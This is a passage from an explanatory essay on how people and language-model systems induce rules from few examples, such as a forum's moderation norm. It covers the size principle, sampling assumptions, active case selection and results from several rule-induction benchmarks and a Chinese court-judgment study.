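Examples can sometimes favor one rule over another even when both rules fit them. Suppose one rule covers 10 kinds of post and another covers those 10 and 30 more. The moderators supply four removed posts, all from the first 10 kinds. If somebody drew them at random from the posts that the true rule covers, with every kind equally likely, each has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the broad rule. Over four posts, the ratio is (40/10)^4, or 256 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. Psychologists use the term "size principle" for this tendency of each further example to increase the ratio in favor of smaller rules, among rules that fit the examples.

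May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the idea with a friend who picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it 12 times, getting less than six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

The eight examples are very weak evidence that the moderators meant to leave outsiders unprotected, because most of the posts that the forum should remove insult members. Of the 350 such posts each month, 300 do. Even if the norm covered everyone, four removed posts drawn at random would all insult members 54% of the time. Four removed posts that all insult members therefore favor the members-only rule by just 1.9 to 1, and it would take 20 to reach odds of 20 to 1.

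The argument also depends on how the examples were chosen. Under *strong sampling*, someone draws them from the posts that the rule covers, and the size principle applies. Under *weak sampling*, the posts are chosen in some other way, for example at random from all traffic, and moderators then mark them. In that case, the verdicts don't change the relative probability of two rules that both fit them.

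Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, argue that most real situations fall in between. They imagine someone learning how strong beer is from two bottles of Victoria Bitter, one of Tooheys New and one of Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5% alcohol. Treating these as four independent draws from all beers would make a Belgian beer at 8.5% very surprising. But two of the four are the same beer, and all are Australian brands that tend to be sold in the same places. Their model gives each example a probability θ of being an informative draw:

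probability of an example = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

Here |X| is the number of possible items and |h| is the number that the rule covers. For rules that cover 10 and 40 of 100 kinds of post, the odds of 256 to 1 fall to about 98 to 1 when θ is one half and about 7 to 1 when θ is one tenth. In their experiments, most people behaved as if θ lay somewhere between zero and one, but the value varied a lot from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, likewise found that people followed the size principle more often when told that the examples were drawn from the category, though not consistently.

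### When the operator picks striking cases

Operators rarely draw examples at random. They tend to pick what comes to mind, and blatant cases come to mind first.

Suppose the moderators want to remove all 40 kinds of hostile post, including sarcasm and veiled threats, and 10 of those kinds are crude name-calling. They supply four examples, all crude name-calling. A learner that assumes strong sampling favors a rule that covers only name-calling by 256 to 1. But the moderators would have picked the same four posts under either rule, so the correct ratio is 1 to 1. All four labels are correct, yet more examples chosen in the same way would make the learner more confident in the wrong rule. Navarro and colleagues make the same point with European naturalists who had seen many swans, all white, but none from Australia.

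An operator who tries to be helpful can mislead a learner in the opposite direction. A good teacher picks examples near the edges of a rule to show how far it extends. A learner that takes these examples for a random sample may conclude that edge cases are common, or fail to infer that the rule stops there. The remedy in both situations is to tell the learner how the examples were chosen, or at least to stop it from treating the absence of a kind of post as evidence.

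### Ellis's model: a language model proposes, Bayes' rule decides

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, turns this reasoning into a working system. One of the tests is the number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that share a hidden property and rate how likely other numbers are to share it. The system works as follows:

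1. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, reads the example numbers and proposes up to about 100 descriptions in English, such as "powers of two".
2. Codex translates each description into a Python program, which lists the numbers that it covers.
3. The system weights each description by its prior probability times the probability of the examples. The second factor includes the size principle, with a small allowance for examples that don't fit.
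4. To judge a new number, the system adds up the weights of all the descriptions that cover it.

The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "even numbers", which covers 50 numbers, and "powers of two", which covers seven, counting 1. The size principle favors the powers of two by (50/7)^4, or about 2,600 to 1. People given those four numbers were almost certain that other powers of two belonged, thought 24 possible, and thought 23 extremely unlikely.

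The language model makes the search manageable. With 50 to 100 proposals, the system closely matched the average ratings of eight people, while an earlier model of the same game needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was poor when Ellis had the system guess descriptions without the examples.

A harder test used 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest shape, provided that it is blue", which 1,596 people had tried to learn from batches of colored shapes. In this test, the examples were labeled yes or no, and the formula has no size term. The system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy, better than GPT-4 alone on both measures. It needed a prior that Ellis had fitted to human judgments, because an off-the-shelf prior depended too much on a rule's wording and too little on its meaning.

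This is good evidence that a language model's guesses become more useful when something weighs them against each other. It is weaker evidence about moderation, because all the concepts translate cleanly into code, unlike "insult". The prior was also tuned to match people in general, so an operator with unusual norms might do better with a different one. A system that averages over 50 weighted rules is also harder to audit, because it has no single rule to show. If it prints only the rule with the most weight, its decisions can still differ from that rule.

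*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to cases that arrive one at a time. The system keeps a small pool of candidate rules, has GPT-4 revise some of them after each case, and reweights the pool. For number concepts, the prior shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each extra word in the description. If the forum used that prior, "Remove posts that insult anyone" would start 2.7 times as likely as "Remove posts that insult another member", which is one word longer. This outweighs the 1.9 to 1 advantage that the size principle gives the longer rule, so a one-word difference in length would decide whether the favored rule protects outsiders.

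The order of cases also affects which rule people choose. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it. When 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the exception. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system reproduced this effect. It anchored more strongly when it had a smaller pool of candidate rules, as people do when they are doing a second task at the same time. Full Bayesian reasoning would give the same result in any order, so an operator can shuffle the cases, run the system again, and treat any change in the rule as a warning.

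### How people infer the scope of a moral rule

Moral rules raise the same problem, since children hear "don't do that" far more often than they hear where a rule ends. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle explains some of the moral distinctions people learn. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than one that also forbids letting it happen. If every violation a learner sees is a case of someone causing the outcome, the narrower rule predicts the examples better.

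Their experiments fit this account. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the paper, participants who learned from examples of people causing an outcome applied the rule to other such acts, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. They applied it to such failures only when the examples included them.

One example seems to be enough, though. The size principle can't easily explain this, because a single case shifts the odds only by the ratio of the two sizes. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also learn what rules are usually like. Participants who had first learned three rules against letting something happen were more likely to read a new rule that way. An operator's earlier rules might help a proposer for the same reason, if the new norm resembles the old ones.

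Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how people infer who a rule applies to. They randomly assigned 480 adults to one of four versions of an imaginary island, three with two invented groups (the Hibbles and the Glerks) and one with a single group. About 35% of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. In the two-group versions, the adults saw four ribbon-wearers from one group marked as breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. By the size principle, if the rule covers everybody, four violations that all come from one group are a suspicious coincidence when that group is small but not when it is large.

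| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Bayesian model with no initial preference: rule covers the other group | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. That can't fully explain the results, because if we read the percentages as probabilities, as the comparison does, the initial preference would have to vary from about 240 to 1 in the first row to 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. Many participants probably also gave the four violations less weight than four independent draws should get, much as Navarro and colleagues' model would predict. Children aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever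 the size of the group.

A person and a system that applies the size principle at full strength may therefore infer different rules from the same four cases. The operator who supplied the cases will probably expect the broader rule.

*Learning social rules* makes a different objection, that understanding a rule includes asking what it is for. Someone who uses a loophole follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. If the cycling forum bans insults so that members keep posting, insults to a mechanic who never visits may not matter, but they do if the ban is meant to keep the site civil. The eight verdicts fit both purposes, so one sentence from the moderators about the purpose would be more useful than many further verdicts of the same kind.

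### One precedent, many rules

Lawyers have long argued about how to draw a rule from a single decided case. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care.

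Arthur Goodhart's 1930 article *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* had proposed finding the rule in a decision like this by identifying the facts that the judge treated as material and the decision that the judge based on them. Julius Stone replied in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959) that this leaves the rule open even if everyone agrees on the material facts, because each fact can be described at several levels of generality. The snail might stand for snails, any foreign body or any hidden defect, and the ginger beer for bottled drinks, food and drink or any manufactured product. With five material facts and four ways of describing each, one decision fits 4^5 = 1,024 rules.

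Always choosing the narrowest rule doesn't help. Karl Llewellyn joked in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) about a court that gets rid of an unwelcome precedent by confining it to red-haired people named Walpole in pale magenta Buicks. The size principle has the same flaw without a sensible prior. As Partington and colleagues note, it then favors the rule that covers only the observed examples.

Courts have two advantages over a model that reads the forum's verdicts. Judges give reasons, which at least indicate which facts mattered, and later cases test how far the rule goes. In 1935 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, applied *Donoghue* to a man who had caught dermatitis from chemicals left in woolen underwear. That eliminated every version of the rule limited to food and drink. But courts have to wait for somebody to sue. (Researchers have also had models draw rules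 from actual judgments, which a later section covers.)

### Choosing the next case

The system can look for a post on which its leading candidate rules disagree and ask the operator for a verdict, so the operator doesn't have to wait. The table shows five rules that all fit the forum's eight examples, and what each would do with five new posts.

| New post | Contains "idiot", "clown", "moron" or "stupid" | Insults a member | Insults anyone | Insults a member, except friendly banter | Is hostile to a member | Information (bits) |
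|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom, you muppet, see you Sunday as usual!" | keep | remove | remove | keep | keep | 0.97 |
| "The mechanic on Mill Road is a cretin." | keep | keep | remove | keep | keep | 0.72 |
| "Marta, you cretin." | keep | remove | remove | remove | remove | 0.72 |
| "Marta, post here again and I'll come to your house." | keep | keep | keep | keep | remove | 0.72 |
| "Which pump fits this valve?" | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | 0 |

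The last column shows the expected information from the verdict on each post, if the five rules are equally likely and the moderators answer reliably. If p is the total probability of the rules that would remove the post, the expected information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is highest, at one bit, when the rules split evenly, and zero when they all give the same verdict. The system should therefore ask about Tom first. If the moderators say "remove", two rules are left, and the verdict on the post about the mechanic decides between them. If they say "keep", three rules are left, and at most two more questions are needed to narrow them to one.

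Chosen cases narrow down the candidate rules far more efficiently than random ones. Only one post in 200 insults an outsider, so a system that waits for random posts would need 200 on average to find one that separates "insults a member" from "insults anyone". If some post always splits the remaining candidates in half, ten verdicts can reduce 1,000 rules to one. The sample bound requires 199 random cases, and even those guarantee only a rule that is probably wrong no more than 5% of the time. Real candidates won't always split so evenly, but chosen cases will still need far fewer verdicts.

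Piriyakulkij and colleagues use the same measure, expected information gain, to choose tests. A language model suggests possible tests, and the system picks the one that scores highest under its current pool of rules. In a simulated shop, an assistant that chose its questions this way learned more from each answer than one using ordinary prompting, and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

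Operators can also spot gaps in the examples without any calculation. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed the demonstrations in their *HERO'S JOURNEY* games to determine the hidden rule. Where two traits of an enemy each settle a different feature of the weapon needed, the demonstrations vary one trait while holding the other fixed, and every value of each trait appears at least once. The forum's examples fail a similar check. They include insults to members, harmless posts that address members and harmless posts that don't, but no insults to non-members, the only case where a rule against insulting "another member" and a rule against insulting "anyone" give different results.

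One limit of the method is that the moderators' norm may not be among the candidate rules, whereas the customer's product was always on the shop's list. If the norm is missing, the questions only separate wrong rules from each other, and the system can become confident in the best of them. For example, if every candidate ignores sarcasm, the candidates won't differ on it, so the system will never ask about it. The system also needs negative tests, which Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models often neglect to make.

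The most informative posts also tend to be borderline ones, on which moderators are least reliable. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system initially assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, so a single verdict shifts the odds between two rules by a factor of 99. If moderators would contradict themselves on such a post 30% of the time, the factor should be only 2.3, and it makes sense to ask several moderators or try several similar posts. Sometimes moderators will have no settled view until the question makes them form one.

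Cases chosen to split the candidates are not a random sample, so a rule's score on them doesn't estimate its error rate on ordinary posts, and the size principle doesn't apply to them. An operator who has used a dozen such questions to settle on a rule still needs the 60 fresh random cases to check it, or more if the errors that matter are rare.

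## Experiments in which the true rule is known

The forum's moderators can't compare an induced rule with their norm directly, because they never wrote the norm down. In experiments, researchers choose a rule, generate examples from it, and compare the rule a model writes with the one they chose. Most of these rules concern lists of numbers, strings of letters or invented worlds, so the error rates don't apply to a forum. But the experiments can measure how often a system gives right answers while its written rule is wrong, which is hard to do with real cases.

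### Right answers alongside wrong rules

In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the Hypothesis Search procedure with GPT-4o on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. One such rule might remove duplicates and sort the rest from largest to smallest. Each rule had 11 trials. GPT-4o saw no examples in the first trial and ten in the last, and in every trial it had to transform one new list. Five runs gave a total of 5,500 trials.

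In each trial, GPT-4o wrote 64 hypotheses in English, condensed them into eight, and wrote programs based on those eight. A language model then compared each hypothesis with a description of the true rule and marked it correct only if the two had the same meaning. At least one of the 64 was correct in 46.4% of trials, and at least one of the eight was correct in 34.5%. Yet the programs solved the held-out list in 62.0% of trials.

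| What GPT-4o wrote in English | Trials | Held-out list solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct rule that survived condensing | 1,896 | 1,818 | 95.9% |
| a correct rule that condensing lost | 665 | 501 | 75.3% |
| no correct rule | 2,948 | 1,092 | 37.0% |

(The published counts add up to nine more than 5,500, which is too few to matter.)

A program can succeed even if the English hypothesis is wrong, because GPT-4o saw the examples again when it wrote the program. The prompt offered the hypothesis only as guidance that the model "may want to use", so GPT-4o could ignore it and work from the examples. A single held-out list is also an easy test, because different rules can give the same output. For example, "remove the first number" and "remove the largest number" both turn 9, 4, 2 into 4, 2.

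An operator who reads only the rules would therefore learn little from the system's success. According to the counts in the table, none of the eight rules the system kept is correct in 47% of the trials in which it solved the held-out list. Similarly, Parab and colleagues report that 45.4% of the programs that passed the held-out test failed when the grader compared them with the true rule.

A perfect fit to the examples was reliable only when the text contained a correct rule. Programs that fit every example got the held-out list wrong in 2% of trials where a correct rule had survived condensing, compared with 71% where GPT-4o had written no correct rule. Many of the failures in the latter group probably come from trials with very few examples, where almost any program fits.

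Part of the failure came from condensing, which lost about a quarter of the correct rules. GPT-4o was prompted to sort the 64 hypotheses into eight groups and combine the ideas in each group into one rule, so a correct hypothesis could easily gain a wrong condition from others in its group. An operator who wants to audit such a system should keep the original hypotheses as well as the summary.

One trial in 11 had no examples. If GPT-4o never guessed the correct rule in those trials, it wrote a correct one in about 51% of the others. The 62.0% figure is generous because when several programs tied for the best fit, only one of them had to succeed. Averaged over tied programs, accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 52.1% for people and 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly. The grader could also have made mistakes in either direction. A newer model would surely write more correct rules than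 GPT-4o did, but the gap between text and program comes partly from the design, which lets the program's writer ignore the text.

### Finding a rule and applying it

A model can also find the right rule and then misapply it. *MatheMagic*, the test with altered arithmetic, separates this error from failure to find the rule. O'Brien and colleagues used nine kinds of alteration and five sets of 405 problems. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the problems, so a model that learned nothing would still score about 20%.

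In most of the wrong answers the researchers examined, the model had correctly applied a wrong rule. When GPT-5 had eight examples, 98.3% of its wrong answers followed from the rule it had stated, but only 19.7% of those rules counted as correct inductions. With 512 examples, none of the rules did. For Qwen2.5 72B with eight examples, the figures were 85.0% and 6.6%. This kind of failure is better for an auditor than the one in Parab and colleagues' experiment, because the text contains the mistake that causes the wrong answer.

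Whether a model has more trouble finding the rule or doing the calculation depends on the rule. When the alteration reversed the digits of every number, Qwen2.5 72B scored 24.9% with 512 examples and 85.3% when the prompt also stated the rule, so its difficulty was in finding the rule. When the alteration converted results to another number base, it scored 36.0% from examples and 43.6% with the rule stated, so most of the difficulty was in the calculation.

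Giving familiar symbols new meanings caused more errors than introducing new notation. Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% with eight examples when a letter stood for an operation, as in "5 A 4", but 28.8% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. Moderators who use "spam" to mean any post about electric bikes might therefore get a better rule by calling those posts "category A".

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version in which every example followed a different alteration, so no single rule could explain them. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of its answers to this version, but in only 14.5% when the examples shared a rule. The models therefore weren't simply dismissing odd examples as mistakes, since a shared rule changed Qwen's answers even when it couldn't work out the rule.

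### Examples that determine the rule

The demonstrations in *HERO'S JOURNEY* determine the hidden rule, so ambiguous examples can't explain why a model infers a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues tested six models on eight types of task, with 20 variants of each.

One of these tasks has the same form as a moderation rule with an exception. The player has to defeat a guardian, and the guardian's class determines the size of weapon required. But if the guardian's role is chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon), the player needs a "great" weapon whatever the class. Seven demonstrations show every class with an ordinary role and two of the classes with the chirurgeon role. Four irrelevant demonstrations are mixed in. The test includes a chirurgeon of a class that the player has never seen with that role.

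Models played the game and, separately, described the rule. A language model graded each description 0, 1 or 2, and agreed with two human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. In the table, the rule scores run from 0 to 1. The playing score combines the success rate with how few attempts the player needed, so a player who always succeeds on the first attempt gets 1.

| Player | Playing score, exception task | Rule score, exception task | Average rule score, all eight tasks |
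|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| People | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4-mini played the exception task slightly better than people but was much worse at describing its rule. Gemini-3.1-Flash played adequately but never got credit for its description. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models sometimes copy an item from the demonstrations instead of working out the rule. On a task where the guardian's class determines what its role controls, two models' scores more closely followed the odds of succeeding by copying than the amount of information in the demonstrations.

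The comparison with people is rough because there were only seven participants, and each attempted one variant per task. Model responses also had a limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which may have hurt models that do better with long reasoning.

Another experiment is relevant to how many cases an operator needs. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B a third, two thirds, all, or twice the demonstrations needed to determine the rule. On several tasks, including the one with the exception, playing scores rose with the number of demonstrations until there were enough to determine the rule, then leveled off.

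Even abundant examples don't guarantee a correct rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "*a* becomes *b* when it follows *b*". The rules came from three families for which a known algorithm can recover the exact answer from a modest set of examples, and the models were told which family the rule belonged to. In one setting, with four letters and three rules to find, 340 examples determine the answer for one of the families, and the models received twice the necessary set.

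OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the six models, found between 63% and 73% of the true rules, depending on the family. Between 60% and 69% of the rules it wrote were correct. But its complete list of rules reproduced all the examples for only five of 30 problems, and no other model's list did so for any problem. These are early 2025 models, so the scores are out of date. The difference between the measures is still relevant, because a moderation policy with three clauses can also be wrong as a whole even if most of its clauses are correct.

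When Hua and colleagues gave the models four or five times as many examples as necessary, the share of problems with a perfect fit fell almost to zero. Repeating the necessary examples until the prompt was equally long lowered the share much less, so prompt length can't explain most of the fall. In *MatheMagic*, more examples mostly helped, and GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with 512 examples than with eight. Operators should therefore test whether adding examples helps the particular model they use.

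Unexpectedly, the models in *InductionBench* wrote rules that were too general more often than rules that were too specific, leaving aside rules that were missing or completely wrong. They tended to omit part of a condition, which in the forum would be like writing "remove insults" when the norm covers only insults to members. Some of the overly specific rules were more long-winded than mistaken, because they listed separate cases that a single rule could have covered.

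### One wrong verdict in ten

Some of the examples will contain moderators' mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, gave models ten examples of a hidden rule, some of them corrupted, and warned the models that there might be corrupted examples. The models wrote each rule as a Python function, which had to give the right output for all ten new inputs.

On 250 rules for transforming lists, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.9% with clean examples to 36.9% with one corrupted example in ten, 31.9% with two and 26.1% with three. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, started higher but lost more from the first corrupted example, falling from 76.0% to 68.4%.

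An operator can't conclude from a stable average score that any particular rule is stable. DeepSeek-R1 also tried 100 tasks with a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y, and so on. It solved 65 with clean examples and 65 with one corrupted example in ten, but the second set included 15 tasks it had failed with clean examples and left out 15 it had solved. The corruption may not have caused all of these changes, since running the model twice on the same clean examples would probably change some results too.

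Li and colleagues reduced the damage by asking for rules from the full set of examples and from several random subsets, some of which leave out the mistake. Software then picks the rule that fits the most examples, and the model revises it. With one corrupted example in ten, GPT-4o's success rate on lists was 57.2% with this method and 42.4% with a majority vote among several reasoned attempts. A forum could do the same with its verdicts, and moderators should recheck any post whose removal changes the rule.

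### Models that look for counterexamples

*FalsifyBench* provides the most direct evidence on negative tests because the model chooses its own tests, whereas the researchers chose the examples in the experiments above. Bertolazzi and colleagues had 12 models play 100 games. Each game has a hidden category, such as "animal", and begins with three items from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". On each turn, the model either proposes three more items and learns whether all three fit, or guesses the category. It has 20 turns and may guess more than once.

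The opening items suggest a rule that is too narrow, so a model whose guess is "vertebrate" needs to test items that don't fit that guess, such as three insects.

This is how GPT-5.2-Chat won a game in which the hidden category was "body part" and the opening items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, all of them sense organs:

1. It tested three more exotic sense organs. They fit, and its hypothesis was that the items were specialized sensory organs.
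2. It tried a retina, a cochlea and a neuron, including the neuron to see whether something that was not a sense organ would fit. The set failed.
3. It tested whether a more ordinary sensory structure would count, using a taste bud and two exotic organs. They fit.
4. It guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong.
5. It tested a retina, a cochlea and the lining of the nose. They fit.
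6. It tested a heart, a kidney and a lung. They also fit, although none is a sense organ.
7. It guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

By the fourth turn, the model had a rule that agreed with every result so far. It had even tried a negative test, a neuron, but a neuron falls outside both the narrow category and the true one, so the test could not distinguish them. The model kept looking only because it received feedback in the game that its guess was wrong. A model that writes a moderation policy gets no such feedback and would probably have stopped at "sensory organs". The sixth test was decisive because it used items within the body that have no sensory function. The equivalent test for the forum is a post with the same insult, aimed at a mechanic instead of a member.

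GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, the highest share, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 won 41%, the best result among models without extended reasoning. The small GPT-5-Nano won only 12% despite using extended reasoning. A game counted as won even if the model had made several wrong guesses, so these figures overstate how often a model's first guess was right.

Models that made a larger share of confirming tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming, compared with 66–82% for the models without extended reasoning. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, an average player would win about 10% of the time with only confirming tests and about 88% with only negative tests.

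This doesn't prove that telling a model to make negative tests would have such a large effect. Stronger models may make more negative tests and also be better in other ways. The same pattern also appears within models. GPT-5.2-Chat made confirmatory tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% of the time in games it lost. But some categories may have been hard enough to cause both the losses and the poor tests. The researchers also designed the games so that the first hypothesis would usually be too narrow, which is when negative tests are most useful.

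Good tests don't help a model that can't interpret the results. In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the category was "artifact" and the opening items were electrical parts. By turn 14, the results had shown that gears, chairs, cars, desks and sofas fit, and that a set containing a rock, a tree and a river did not. "Man-made objects" would have explained every result, but the model guessed "non-living things", tried theories about syllables and final letters, guessed "countable nouns", and ran out of turns. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one theory about the words themselves, such as their spelling.

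### Newer models leave things out

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each of 256 simulated situations in fields such as finance and healthcare, a hidden rule based on a few relevant facts about each case determines which of four actions is best. The model can try out cases of its own before deciding real ones. Partway through, the rule changes without warning.

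The models also reported, in a structured format rather than in sentences, which facts mattered and in which direction. These reports show what a written rule would have contained. About 95% of the facts that Gemini 3.8 Flash listed were relevant, but it left out about a third of the relevant facts. For GPT-6 Sol, 79% of the listed facts were relevant, and it left out 31% of the relevant ones. A moderator who checked each condition in a rule like Gemini's would find almost no errors, because the rule's main fault is that it omits conditions.

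The models also often failed to detect the change of rule. Across the eight models, 36.3% of the eligible reports were identical before and after it. The models were better at detecting that a new fact had become relevant than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. Forum norms also change. If moderators start to tolerate banter they used to remove, a system that keeps adding new verdicts to old ones may not revise its rule.

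When the researchers forced the models to try more cases, accuracy (adjusted so that random choices score zero) fell by an average of 2.0 points, but it rose by 9.4 points when the models could keep the cases they had already decided in view. The models seem to have been better at learning from evidence than at choosing which evidence to collect, though the researchers did not measure the quality of the tests directly. This is a reason for operators to supply some of the test cases themselves.

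### Error rates and their denominators

The table gives one or two results from each experiment, usually for the best model. Only the experiments in rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 grade a rule stated in ordinary words.

| Study and model | What counts as an error | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parab and colleagues, GPT-4o | none of the eight rules is correct | 5,500 trials with 0–10 examples | 65.5% |
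| The same | none of the eight rules is correct | 3,411 trials with the held-out list solved | 47% |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Chat | never names the hidden category | 100 games of up to 20 turns | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, GPT-5 | wrong answer to a new problem | 2,025 problems with eight examples each | 26.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | points lost for describing the rule | all points available on 160 task variants | 59% |
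| Hua and colleagues, o3-mini | the list of rules fails on at least one example | 30 problems | 83% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | the program fails on at least one of ten new lists | 250 rules, clean examples | 24.0% |
| The same | the program fails on at least one of ten new lists | 250 rules, one corrupted example in ten | 31.6% |
| Wang, Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | a relevant fact is missing from the report | all relevant facts | 33% |

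The tasks and standards differ, so it would not make sense to rank the models or methods by these rates, or to average them. The table supports the conclusion that induced rules are wrong often enough to need checking, but not an overall error rate.

### How closely artificial rules resemble social norms

Artificial rules are easier to induce than norms in some ways. Every example has a definite verdict, the rule exists before anyone looks for it, and a grader can usually tell whether two wordings of the rule are equivalent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that formal tasks like theirs leave out ambiguous rules such as social norms. On the forum, two moderators may agree that "insult another member" is the right rule and still disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is an insult.

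In other ways, norms are easier. Nobody can guess from general knowledge that chirurgeons require great weapons, but a language model's training data includes many community guidelines, which show what they usually prohibit. A model may therefore do much better on common norms, though not on unusual ones, than the results in the table.

*FalsifyBench* is probably the closest to moderation, because its rules are ordinary words and its categories nest, much as "insults to members" falls within "insults to anyone". But its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which experts have already decided what belongs in each category. Most models won no more than 30% of the games about artifacts, the most varied category, while GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals. Hostility also takes many dissimilar forms, so it may be more like "artifact" than "animal", although no one has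 tested this.

An operator can get a more relevant error rate by running the same kind of experiment on a written policy. The forum's moderators could take 20 clauses from other communities' rules, choose eight posts to illustrate each clause as they normally would, and ask the model to recover the clause from the posts alone. This would show them how often the model fails with their way of choosing examples and the kinds of rule they care about. The measured error rate would probably still be too low, since somebody has already managed to put each clause into words.

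## Rules drawn from court judgments, moderation records and annotated text

Courts, online platforms and text-labeling projects keep records of decided cases, and most also have a written rulebook. Researchers can use these records to test rule induction on norms that people actually apply. The results are harder to score than those for artificial rules, because the people who decided the cases sometimes departed from the rulebook or followed unwritten habits.

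### Chinese court judgments

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, gave models sets of five to ten Chinese court judgments and asked for the rules behind them. They drew on more than nine million cases from the public database China Judgments Online and grouped those that cited the same articles of law. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then rewrote the judgments under four headings: facts, proceedings, legal analysis and outcome. It removed the article numbers and described offenses in plain words, changing "theft" to "caused property loss to others", so a model couldn't simply look up a named offense and repeat the statute.

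Each rule has three parts: a condition, the conduct that the rule allows, requires or forbids, and a legal consequence. Rules are either explicit or implicit. Explicit rules come from the statutory articles that the courts cited and apply to every case in the set. Implicit rules appear in no statute but describe what the judges did in more than half of the cases. For one set of arson cases, an explicit rule was that endangering public safety by arson or explosion carries three to ten years in prison. An implicit rule was that a defendant who surrenders and confesses truthfully gets a sentence 20–40% shorter.

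Three law graduate students wrote 711 explicit and 421 implicit reference rules for 216 sets. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each induced rule with the reference rules and counted it as correct only if it was logically equivalent to one of them, with no partial credit. The researchers checked 114 of these grades and agreed with about 97%.

In the table, precision is the share of a model's rules that were correct, and the other two columns show the share of reference rules the model recovered.

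| Model and method | Precision | Explicit rules recovered | Implicit rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted directly | 70.9% | 74.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 71.8% | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 81.0% | 41.6% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted directly | 62.8% | 66.1% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, induce-and-verify loop | 57.0% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
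| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 61.1% | 73.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, induce-and-verify loop | 62.2% | 88.2% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 8B, prompted directly | 44.8% | 48.7% | 21.4% |
| Ministral 8B, fine-tuned on other sets | 72.5% | 83.3% | 58.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the models that Fan and colleagues prompted directly, going by F1. Even so, about three in ten of its rules were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the explicit rules and more than half of the implicit ones. An auditor who read its list and struck out every bad rule would still know less than half of the courts' unwritten practice. (All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.)

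Fan and colleagues offer two reasons why models recover more explicit rules than implicit ones. Explicit rules hold in every case of a set, and models whose training data included Chinese law may recognize statute-like patterns even without the article numbers. Because of the second reason, the explicit scores probably overstate how well a model would induce a norm it had never seen in writing. The implicit scores are closer to the forum's situation.

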